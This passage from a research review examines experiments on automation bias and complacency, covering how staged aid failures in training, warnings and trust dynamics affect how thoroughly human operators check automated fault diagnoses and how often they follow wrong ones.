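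Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs. Given the evidence, this seems the safer policy, although no single experiment here settles how far distrust spreads. Operators who have met only missed alarms remain exposed to wrong diagnoses if their distrust does not spread. Even if it does, they may not check each function as closely as it deserves. In Jackson's experiment, the spread of distrust led people to make less use of a drone that never failed.

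## One early failure followed by up to twenty correct diagnoses

Training with failures helps little if its effect wears off once the aid has been right for a while. Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether this happens in an experiment reported in 2010. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of their work with the aid, and the other two did not. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before it gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues described the same experiment more fully in 2012, in the article that also contains their experiment with 56 students, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

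The early failure came after training, at the start of the working session. On the first day, the students spent about four hours learning to find and repair seven faults by hand. On the second, they took a 45-minute test of these skills, and only those who passed could continue. The third day began with an introduction to the aid and a short practice trial in which every diagnosis was correct. The experimenters gave everyone the usual warning to check the aid's diagnoses. In the working session that followed, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students.

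A session with 5 correct diagnoses lasted one 30-minute block, and a session with 20 lasted four blocks. The experimenters told all the students to expect five blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end. The aid was the most automated version, which carries out the whole repair as soon as the operator confirms the diagnosis, so accepting a diagnosis took almost no effort.

Because the failure came during work, it probably resembled a real one more than a failure in a training exercise would. Trainees who suspect that an instructor staged a failure may not trust the aid any less because of it. The experiment is good evidence of how one failure affects people already using an aid, but only indirect evidence about training.

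### Trust came back, but checking stayed high

The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The experimenters hid their interest in trust by putting the question in a list of 18 questions about all parts of the plant. They analysed trust and checking over time only for the two groups with long sessions.

After the practice trial, trust was fairly high in both of these groups. Among students who had no early failure, it rose further over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting point. Among those who had the early failure, trust was still clearly reduced after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten, but was still lower than the other group's when the last block began. The second failure reduced it again, though by less than the first.

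Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the early failure. This figure is rough because nobody recorded how much the students trusted the aid after 20 correct diagnoses. The last rating before the final failure came after 15, and the aid had failed again by the next one. The size of the first drop in trust is also uncertain, because the students had already seen five correct diagnoses when they first rated the aid after the early failure.

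Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Neither group's score changed significantly over the four blocks, so the extra checking persisted even though trust partly recovered. Manzey and colleagues infer that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the aid.

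This result helps narrow down why failures make people check more. The extra fault-finding practice that trainees get from wrong diagnoses can hardly explain much of the difference here, because the early failure gave them at most one additional fault to work out, after hours of practice and a test they had all passed.

Another possibility was that people match their checking to the failure rate they have seen. By the end of a long session, students who met the early failure had seen one wrong diagnosis in 21. Someone who tracked that rate closely might have begun to check less, but the students did not measurably do so. Still, one in 21 is a high rate for an operator who takes wrong repairs seriously. If they think checking is worthwhile whenever the aid is wrong more than once in 50 diagnoses, 20 correct ones give them no reason to stop.

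Students who met a wrong diagnosis at the outset may have made a habit of a thorough routine before they could learn a shorter one. If so, the same failure might have less effect on an operator who has already worked with the aid for months. The experiment can't test this, because no group had its first failure mid-session and then kept working.

### The two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues use two feedback loops to explain how trust and checking develop. In the loop they call positive, an operator sees a correct diagnosis, trusts the aid a little more and checks the next diagnosis a little less. Since the aid is usually right, skipping a check has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to skip more. A more reliable aid interrupts this loop less often. Andreas Luedtke and Claus Moebus had described a similar process as "learned carelessness".

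In the negative loop, a wrong diagnosis lowers the operator's trust, and the operator checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success, and the trust ratings fit that expectation.

However, a slow recovery does not prove that people overreact to failures. Suppose an operator's trust in an aid matches the proportion of its diagnoses that have been correct. If the aid has been right 19 times out of 20, one more error lowers its record from 95 per cent to about 90 per cent (19 out of 21). It then needs 19 more correct diagnoses to return to 95 per cent (38 out of 40). An aid that has been right in a proportion *r* of cases needs *r*/(1 − *r*) correct diagnoses to make up for one error. Trust therefore takes longer to recover when the aid has a better record, even if the operator gives every case equal weight.

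The Berlin experiment also included only one or two failures per person. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust in much more detail. Their 75 participants had to recognise pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they made a choice, received an aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct, then rated their trust in the aid. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each success or failure changed that trust.

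Failures again changed trust more than successes did. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, so part of this asymmetry could come from the same arithmetic. If operators simply kept a running average of the aid's accuracy, a failure would change that average 2.3 times as much as a success at 70 per cent, and nine times as much at 90 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also found that trust in the aid fell more after a failure when the participant's final answer was wrong. If this holds for fault diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis may reduce trust more if the trainee accepts it than if they catch it. In the Berlin experiment, some students may have accepted the early wrong diagnosis and spent extra time controlling the plant by hand, while others rejected it. Comparing the two groups could have provided evidence on this, but neither publication reports how many of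 the 44 students accepted the diagnosis or whether they later behaved differently from the rest.

Trust can also recover for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. Trust rose to 65.6 after the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, although it had not shown that it would fail less often. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust in a robot recovered over later interactions, and it recovered further among people the robot had given an explanation.

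Both robot experiments are a reason to observe what operators do rather than rely on trust ratings, although neither involved checking a diagnosis. An instructor who only asked the Berlin students how much they trusted the aid would have concluded that the effect of the early failure was wearing off.

### Scores near the ceiling

The evidence for the positive loop is weaker on whether higher trust reduces checking. In this experiment, students who experienced no early failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three blocks as it gave correct advice, but they did not check it significantly less.

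The experiment with 56 students provides some evidence that checking declined. Over three blocks, students who used the aid kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings but opened fewer of the other relevant ones. They seem to have learned which readings they could skip. Manzey and colleagues regard this as more efficient, since it saved effort without weakening the verification of any diagnosis.

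Calling that complacency would be a mistake. But the spare readings may help if the operator misreads an essential one, or if the plant develops a fault that the list of necessary readings does not cover. An experiment with a fixed set of faults can't show what operators lose when they stop looking at the spare readings.

Scores this close to 100 per cent also limit how large a difference the comparison can show. The group without the early failure left only 8 per cent of the necessary readings unopened, so the failure could not have raised checking by more than 8 percentage points. The actual increase was 5.4 points, which could be described as a small improvement or as the removal of two-thirds of the lapses. If the average fault requires three readings, 20 faults require 60, and a typical student skipped about five of them without the early failure and one or two with it.

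Manzey and colleagues report that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail neglected some verification, though only a minority went on to follow the wrong diagnosis. The average of 92 per cent therefore does not seem to come from a few students who hardly checked and many who checked everything.

The extra checking did not noticeably slow the students down, as the time between the alarm and their decision did not differ significantly between the groups. This is not surprising, because with three readings per fault, the extra checking amounts to about one additional reading every six faults. At four seconds per reading, that would add less than a second per fault.

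Students checked the aid's diagnoses least thoroughly when checking took the most work. In the experiment with 56 students, users of the aid completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the plant to tell two similar faults apart. For these hardest faults, students with the most automated version of the aid completed significantly fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but left out the interventions. They also identified a fault in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with just over 28 seconds for students with the other two versions, although all three versions displayed the same diagnosis.

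The second experiment used this most automated version for everybody, yet the students still checked almost all the necessary readings. They had just been told to check every diagnosis, they knew they were in an experiment, and the longest session lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that complacency effects usually develop over months and years at work. An operator who has received thousands of correct diagnoses would probably check much less than 92 per cent of the necessary readings. An early failure could then increase checking by more, but its effect would also have more time to fade.

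### Who followed the final wrong diagnosis

Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The error rate was thus 20.5 per cent among students who had not seen the aid fail and 4.5 per cent among those who had. This difference supports the idea that seeing one wrong diagnosis helps people catch the next. The summaries of the first Berlin experiment do not include this breakdown by group.

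The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Manzey and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 5.10, so a difference this large would arise by chance a little over 2 per cent of the time. With so few errors, the ordinary test tends to exaggerate the evidence because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A common correction reduces the value to about 3.7 and raises the probability to about 5.3 per cent. Fisher's exact test, which needs no such correction, gives 4.9 per cent, but would have given about 12 per cent if one more student in the early-failure groups had followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had predicted the direction of the result from their earlier work, which counts in its favour, but on its own the result is borderline.

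Nearly all of the difference in the table comes from the short sessions. After 5 correct diagnoses, six students without the early failure made the error and none with it did, a difference that would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without the early failure and two with it made the error, which is no evidence of a difference.

This matters because the long sessions test whether the protection lasts. Manzey and colleagues write that the persistent checking reduced the probability of a commission error. People did keep checking in the long sessions, but the errors there don't show that the checking helped or that the protection faded. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for lasting vigilance than for lasting protection from error, though with 22 people per group and so few errors, it could easily have missed a real and useful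 benefit.

If the positive loop held, students should have made more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, because they had had more time to grow complacent. Among those without an early failure, errors instead fell from six after 5 correct diagnoses to three after 20. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 46 per cent of the time, so the drop needs no explanation, though students in the long sessions had also had more practice at reading the plant. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that a longer run of correct advice made people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

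Errors were much more common in the first experiment, with 56 students, where 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second experiment, only 3 of the 22 people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure did so. Students in the second experiment had an extra day of preparation and had to pass a practical test, while those in the first only had to pass a written one. The first experiment's wrong diagnosis may also have been harder to refute. The gap between the two experiments is larger than the gap that the early failure made within the second, which suggests that thorough training in fault-finding may protect people at least as well as experiencing a failure does.

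### When checking is not enough

Some people who check properly still follow the aid. In the experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who made the error had checked properly.

They could still diagnose faults. When the aid was switched off in the next block, its former users identified faults about as accurately as they had before using it, and faster. Manzey and colleagues also think it unlikely that the students misunderstood the readings, because all of the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid.

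A better clue is that only the students who caught the error slowed down over the readings. Someone who noticed a contradiction but trusted the aid anyway would probably have slowed down too, so the steady pace of those who missed the error suggests that many of them never noticed a contradiction.

The second experiment tested this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. They could distinguish three ways of making the same error by comparing the answers with the click log.

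Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left at least one necessary reading unopened, as a complacent operator would.

One student discounted the evidence. He opened all the readings and could report that they contradicted the aid, but he followed it anyway and could give no clear reason. Of the 11 errors, only this one was a decision bias in the strict sense.

The other four had opened all the necessary readings without taking them in, and could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared, although he had looked at both. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

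Manzey and colleagues compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a 2007 simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, in which pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator but still made errors about the mode. On this account, the Berlin students kept clicking through the readings as instructed but had stopped thinking about them.

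The interpretation is plausible, though it rests on four people and their memory. The students would have seen a standard nitrogen flow if the aid had been right. They may have paid no attention to the reading, or they may have read it and seen what they expected. They may also have registered the low value briefly and, after accepting the diagnosis, remembered one that fitted it. Questions asked after the decision cannot separate these possibilities. Students who caught the error unsurprisingly remembered the readings better, since an odd value is easier to remember once it has shown that the aid is wrong.

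Still, the memory answers and the viewing times have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the students were unaware of the contradiction. People trained on this plant also seem to overrule the evidence deliberately only in rare cases. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argued in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias come from how people allocate attention, and ten of the 11 errors fit that account.

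The three kinds of error call for different remedies. Requiring operators to open certain readings before they confirm a diagnosis would address incomplete checking, but it would not help operators who open the readings mechanically, and it might lead more operators to do so. Asking them to state what a reading is, or to predict what it should be before opening it, would be more likely to help. Operators who see the contradiction but defer to the aid lack confidence in their own judgement, and having once been right when the aid was wrong might help with that.

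An early failure could work against all three. The verification scores show that it made checking more complete, but an increase of 5.4 percentage points seems small beside a fall in the error rate from 20.5 to 4.5 per cent. If the fall is real, the failure may also have made students think harder about the readings they opened. Similarly, trainees who had met missed alarms looked a little more and made far fewer errors at the first miss. Viewing times for each reading could have tested this, but Manzey and colleagues report them only for the experiment in which nobody met an early failure. They also do not say which kind of error the two students made when, having seen the aid fail, they followed it for a first or second time.

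## A test one week after training

In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) waited a week after training before testing participants. The Berlin students who experienced missed alarms had taken their test on the same day, and those who experienced an early wrong diagnosis were still in the same session when the aid failed again. Sauer, who had developed the original simulator, was by then at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland.

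Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with an aid for diagnosing and repairing faults. One group's aid detected the faults and diagnosed them correctly. The second group's aid was prone to wrong diagnoses, and the third group's was prone to missing faults. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test in which the aid both misdiagnosed and missed faults.

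Besides the delay, the Fribourg design has the advantage of including all three kinds of training in one experiment. The Berlin group studied wrong diagnoses and misses in separate experiments, whose overall error rates were too different for a safe comparison.

### Wrong diagnoses after training with misses

People who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps training protects people only against the kind of failure they experienced in it. The miss-trained group had learned to look for faults when the aid reported none, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Alternatively, learning that an aid misses faults may make people trust it more when it does report one.

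For a simple alarm, that extra trust would make sense. A smoke detector that responds only to thick smoke misses more fires but gives fewer false alarms, so people who know that it misses fires have some reason to believe it when it sounds. Suppose an alarm monitors one value that follows one bell curve when the plant is healthy and another of equal width when it is faulty, with averages three standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the alarm misses 6.7 per cent of faults and sounds for 6.7 per cent of healthy readings. Moving the threshold one standard deviation towards the faulty average raises misses to 30.9 per cent and cuts false alarms to 0.6 per cent.

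But this only makes it more likely that there is a fault. It doesn't help an operator judge whether the aid has named the right cause. The aid's record in training doesn't justify extra trust in its diagnoses either. If it misses two of ten faults, trainees see eight correct diagnoses instead of ten, which is slightly less evidence that its diagnoses are good. People may still reason this way, or may be relieved to get a diagnosis after having to find some faults alone.

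Comparing the miss-trained group with the group whose aid never failed in training can separate the two explanations. If protection is specific to the failure, both groups should follow a wrong diagnosis about equally often. If misses increase trust in diagnoses, the miss-trained group should do worse. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell single out the miss-trained group in their abstract, which hints that it did worse. But the abstract gives no error rates or verification scores for any group, and no result for complacency, although the title lists it as an outcome.

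Error rates might not have settled the matter anyway, because it is hard to show that something makes an error more common when most people already make it. If each group had 15 people and the error rate matched that in the Berlin experiment on misses, about 11 of those who trained with the faultless aid would have followed the wrong diagnosis. Even if all 15 miss-trained people had followed it, chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 10 per cent of the time.

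Verification scores leave more room for a difference, and the Berlin experiment on misses measured them for almost exactly this comparison. Bahner and colleagues found that trainees who had encountered misses verified diagnoses about as thoroughly as trainees who had not. If the misses had increased trust in the diagnoses, the first group should have checked less. The samples were too small to exclude a modest drop, and the test did not follow a week's delay. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it makes specific protection the more likely explanation.

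If experiencing misses protects trainees only against misses, training with misses alone leaves them vulnerable to wrong diagnoses. If misses raise trust in diagnoses, such training makes them more vulnerable, and in that respect an instructor might do better to stage no failures than only misses. In either case, it makes sense to include wrong diagnoses in the training.

The result also bears on whether failures in training help mainly by giving people more practice at finding faults. Trainees whose aid misses a fault have to find and diagnose it alone, so the miss-trained group should have had more of this practice than the group with the faultless aid. Their automation bias was still very high, which suggests that the practice didn't protect them much from a wrong diagnosis, although it may have prevented some errors.

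### Why a wrong diagnosis may catch more people than a miss

Errors from automation bias were much more common when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Wickens and colleagues had also found wrong advice more damaging than missing advice, but in their experiment people knew there was a fault to diagnose. The Fribourg result extends the finding to faults that operators have to discover for themselves. In the Fribourg sample, unlike in the Berlin experiment on misses, some people had prepared for misses and others for wrong diagnoses.

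One possible reason is that the operator has several chances to notice a fault that the automation has missed. The values keep drifting, and any look at the right graph may reveal the problem. If each look has an independent 40 per cent chance of doing so, an operator who looks five times before the value leaves its range will notice the fault 92 per cent of the time. An operator given a wrong diagnosis may decide within seconds whether to accept it. Operators who check it only once, with the same 40 per cent chance of seeing the error, will accept it 60 per cent of the time.

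Part of the gap may come from how researchers count errors. In the Berlin experiments, someone who noticed a missed fault late could still avoid an error, but someone who ordered the wrong repair made one immediately, even if they corrected it a minute later. If the Fribourg researchers counted errors similarly, their result shows that wrong diagnoses produce more errors, but not that they do more harm. In a real plant, a fault that nobody knows about for an hour could easily be worse than a wrong repair that the operator soon discovers.

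### What happened to trust

According to the abstract, the three kinds of training produced different levels of trust in the aid, and these differences disappeared during the test. That wording suggests the differences remained when people returned after a week, though the abstract contains no ratings to confirm it. If they did remain, three hours of work with the aid did more to remove them than a week away from the plant.

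That would not be surprising, even if nobody had forgotten anything. Suppose again that people trust an aid in proportion to its record. One trainee has seen it handle ten faults out of ten and another eight out of ten, a difference of 20 percentage points. Both then see it handle 27 of the same 30 faults correctly. Their overall records are now 37 out of 40 and 35 out of 40, and the difference has shrunk to 5 points. With about 15 people in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so a small remaining difference would probably go undetected.

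The differences in trust between the groups disappeared, but what this means depends on whose trust changed. People who had trained with a faultless aid met their first failures in the test, and their trust may have fallen to the level of the others, who kept the wariness they had learned. Alternatively, trust may have risen in the groups that had trained with failures, which would mean that the effect of the training on trust was wearing off.

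The loss of the trust differences in Fribourg doesn't show what happened to checking, because in the Berlin experiment with the early failure, checking stayed high while trust recovered. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the training had stopped working.

### Training with an aid that was right half the time

A second Fribourg experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that failures in training have lasting benefits. In *Operator adaptation to changes in system reliability under adaptable automation*, Chavaillaz and Sauer (2017) trained 40 people for three hours on a complex process control simulation. The automation was 100 per cent reliable for some and 50 per cent reliable for the others. In a test lasting two and a half hours, it was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable, so reliability fell sharply for some people, rose sharply for others, and changed little or not at all for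 the rest. The abstract does not give the interval between training and test.

Training experience had no strong effect on performance, complacency or the other outcomes. The aid's reliability during the test mattered more. People using the unreliable aid performed worse and were less self-confident, and people using the reliable one showed complacency.

The most relevant participants are those who trained at 50 per cent and then worked at 100 per cent, because they resemble operators who take a course full of staged failures and then go back to an aid that works well. If the failures had made them permanently vigilant, they should have been clearly less complacent than people who had never seen the aid fail, but apparently they weren't. However, if the four groups were equal in size, this comparison has only ten people on each side, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference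 only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Comparing all 20 people from each kind of training lowers the threshold to about 0.9, which is still large. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of training, but the test could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still be useful.

Frequent failures may also be a poor way to produce lasting caution. A trainee who has learned that an aid is right half the time will soon notice if it improves, because such an aid would give five correct diagnoses in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. If the aid had been right 80 per cent of the time, a run would have to reach 16 correct diagnoses to be equally surprising, or 68 if it had been right 95 per cent of the time. People who have seen only rare failures can therefore receive a long run of correct advice without concluding that the aid has improved.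 This might help explain why one wrong diagnosis in Berlin was enough to keep checking higher over 20 correct ones, while much more exposure to failures in Fribourg had no strong lasting effect. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

People whose aid went from 100 to 60 per cent reliability would also have noticed the change quickly, because an aid at 60 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first five attempts. Within a few faults, this group could catch up on anything the others had gained from their training, much as the information group in Berlin seems to have done after its first missed alarm.

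The drop in performance with the less reliable aid is poor evidence that people adapted to it. An operator who accepts every diagnosis will be right 100 per cent of the time with a perfect aid and 60 per cent of the time with the other, without adapting at all. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* addressed this problem with an experiment that measured people's dependence on the automation directly. The researchers noted that performance in an earlier experiment might reflect dependence, in which case dependence would rise and fall with the automation's reliability.

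They also expected trust to decline even among people whose automation was improving, because starting with poor automation might prevent them from developing trust in it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, where participants received immediate feedback on their performance, trust depended on how reliable the automation was at first. Trust then fell both in the group whose automation was improving and in the group whose automation was getting worse, while performance followed the automation's current reliability.

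This contrast probably reflects what the researchers measured. Early failures can still influence how much people say they trust an aid after their performance depends mostly on what the aid is doing now, which is the reverse of the Berlin pattern. But performance differs from checking, since a person's score can follow the aid's reliability whether they check every recommendation or none. These results don't establish a general rule about whether early failures affect behaviour or trust for longer.

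### Operators who choose how much to delegate

In the experiment with 40 participants, operators could also choose among six levels of automation, which differed in how much work the system did. Researchers call this adaptable automation. Most operators chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left them the authority to decide, and they didn't switch often.

This freedom to choose the aid's level of automation makes the results harder to compare with those from Berlin, where the experimenters fixed what the aid did. An operator who chooses a level without diagnoses has none to verify and can't follow a wrong one. At a level where the aid acts without the operator's approval, the operator may have no chance to verify anything before the repair. Averages for complacency or performance may therefore combine people who were doing rather different jobs.

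Training may also change which level of automation people choose, and this could hide its effect on checking. Suppose three of ten people who trained with an unreliable aid come to distrust it so much that they turn its diagnoses off. A researcher can then calculate verification scores only for the other seven, who trust the aid more, and their average may be no higher than that of people who trained with a perfect aid.

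How serious this problem is depends on how much people's choices vary. Sauer and Chavaillaz combined data from five experiments with 154 participants in *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017). About 95 per cent clearly preferred one level of automation and used it more than half of the time. Participants strongly favoured intermediate levels over the extremes, and when they switched levels, they usually made only a small change.

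So most operators probably worked with broadly similar support, and differences in the level they chose are unlikely to explain all of the weak training effect. They could explain some of it, because operators who used one level more than half of the time could still have done much of their work at others, and even neighbouring levels can differ in whether the aid gives a diagnosis or only raises an alarm. The habit of staying at one level also suggests that the choice of level is a crude measure of distrust, since an operator can become more suspicious of an aid and check it more without changing the setting.

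### Time away and time at work

After training, operators may forget what they learned over time, or unlearn it as the aid keeps giving correct diagnoses. The experiment with a week's delay mainly concerns forgetting, because people had no contact with the plant between training and test. The Berlin experiment with up to 20 correct diagnoses mainly concerns unlearning, because everything happened within about two hours.

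Six months after a course, an operator at work may remember the staged failure only vaguely and have seen several hundred correct diagnoses since. None of these experiments tests the delay and the correct diagnoses together, and adding their results would not show the combined effect. Operators who still remember the failure after a week of doing something else might not remember it as well after a week of uneventful shifts.

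The University of Fribourg's *Publications* page lists two experiments with longer breaks: *Effects of extended lay-off period on performance and operator trust under adaptable automation* (Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer, 2016) and *The use of adaptable automation* (Sauer and Chavaillaz, 2017), which combined a long lay-off with changes in reliability. Both concern how skill and trust change when people stop using a system for a long time, so they are relevant to a plant where operators rarely use a particular aid. For an aid in daily use, a more informative experiment would compare people who met failures in training with people who did not. Both groups would work for some weeks with an aid that is always right, and the aid would then give them a wrong diagnosis.

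The table compares how long researchers followed each effect. The comparisons are with people who had not met the failure.

| Experiment and failure | How long followed | Trust | Checking | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: two misses in training | 100-minute session on the same day | No ratings reported | About a third more readings between alarms over nine faults; no detectable difference in checking diagnoses | First miss overlooked by 2 of 11, against 8 of 10; almost no difference at the second |
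| Reichenbach and colleagues: one wrong diagnosis at the start of work | 5 or 20 correct diagnoses | Lower at first, then partly recovered | 97.4 per cent of necessary readings, against 92.0 | Wrong diagnosis followed by 0 of 22, against 6 of 22, after 5 correct ones; 2 of 22, against 3 of 22, after 20 |
| Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell: misses or wrong diagnoses in training | One week, then a three-hour test | Differences disappeared during the test | No figures in the abstract | Very high automation bias when miss-trained people met a wrong diagnosis; no rates in the abstract |
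| Chavaillaz and Sauer: 50 per cent reliability in training | Test of two and a half hours; interval not in the abstract | No separate result in the abstract | No strong effect on complacency | No strong effect on performance; no error rates in the abstract |

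## Being warned of errors compared with meeting them

The Berlin comparisons show what experience adds to a warning, but not what the warning itself achieved, because everyone who used the aid was warned. The warning clearly had limits, since 80 per cent of the trainees who had met no misses overlooked the first one in the test. Researchers in other fields have tested the effects of warnings and lessons alone.

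### Training about automation bias in one- and two-person crews

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether instruction or a second crew member would reduce the two kinds of error. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended the response.

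The 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They then told some crews that they could check the aid's directions, and others that they had to. A third group also had to check every direction, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" with each direction.

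During the test, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directions. On average, crews overlooked 1.85 of the missed events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the wrong directions (commission errors). Only the training made a significant difference, and only to commission errors. Crews who could check made 3.84 of these errors, crews who had to check made 3.31, and crews who had learned about automation bias made 2.59. The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.75 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Crews who had learned about automation bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed each one.

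Skitka reports that crews taught about automation bias did significantly better than both other groups, but the published averages and standard deviations don't fully support this. If each group had 32 crews, those figures imply an F statistic (the usual measure of differences among several groups) of about 3.8, not the reported 12.80. The lower value is still significant (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference between the crews taught about automation bias and those only told to check would not be. It is therefore uncertain whether explaining the errors added anything to the order to check.

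The lesson had also told crews to watch the instruments when the aid was silent, yet it did not significantly reduce omission errors. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because with 32 crews in each group, a comparison of two groups had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 1.3 errors. The average crew made fewer than two. But instruction would plausibly help less with misses, because a silent aid doesn't remind people to check the instruments as a direction does. The Berlin trainees who had met misses did look at the plant more between alarms, so experience may help here in a way that instruction can't.

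Another experiment in the NASA report suggests that people can know an aid is fallible and still stop watching. It compared students who had the aid and had been warned of its errors with students who had no aid. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, the students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing afterwards that it had announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent.

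### A warning in a medical classification task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested short written warnings without any other training. Participants played doctors and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They first practised without the AI. They received feedback on the first six images and had to classify at least five of the next six correctly. A simulated AI then labelled 60 images for them and got ten wrong, all with the same narrow majority of 60 to 40. Afterwards, participants classified 25 images alone.

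The table gives the percentage of errors on the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20 per cent of recommendations are wrong | 13 | 7 |
| | 80 per cent of recommendations are correct | 20 | 13 |
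| | Nothing about accuracy | 29 | 19 |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17 | 14 |
| | Nothing about errors | 30 | 28 |
| 3 (243 people) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32 | 15 |
| | Nothing about errors | 35 | 24 |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4 | 6 |

In the first experiment, while people had the AI, those who read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong differed by about half a standard deviation from those who read nothing about accuracy. People who read that 80 per cent were correct did not differ significantly from either group. So there is only weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy.

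The general warning had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations across the whole task in the second experiment, but it made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction in errors of about 9 percentage points while people had the AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. The warning probably helped a little, but most of the harm remained in the third experiment, where the warned group got 32 per cent of these images wrong, compared with 4 per cent for people without the AI.

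Vicente and Matute think the warning also stopped people from adopting the AI's bias. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not. This suggests the warning helped, but the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant.

All the participants who had the AI encountered its errors, but Vicente and Matute describe feedback only in the practice without it. More than 80 per cent of those in the third experiment said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 16.7. Yet they followed the second five wrong labels more often than the first five. They may have caught some errors without realising how many others they had accepted. The researchers had also kept the first ten images free of wrong labels so that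 nobody would form a bad first impression of the AI, whereas students in the Berlin experiment with one early failure did form one.

### More checking without better decisions

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, measured directly how much people checked, as the Berlin group did. They gave 93 people, most of them psychology students, a dashboard that rated job applicants. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one in each set, and participants could discover this only by opening the pages about an applicant's background. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it. A control group read only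 how the dashboard worked.

People who had read about errors checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed background pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group (an effect of 0.67 standard deviations). For the second, they opened more transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations and spent more time on them (effects of 0.55 to 0.64). These were 4 of 18 comparisons, although 16 were in the same direction. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

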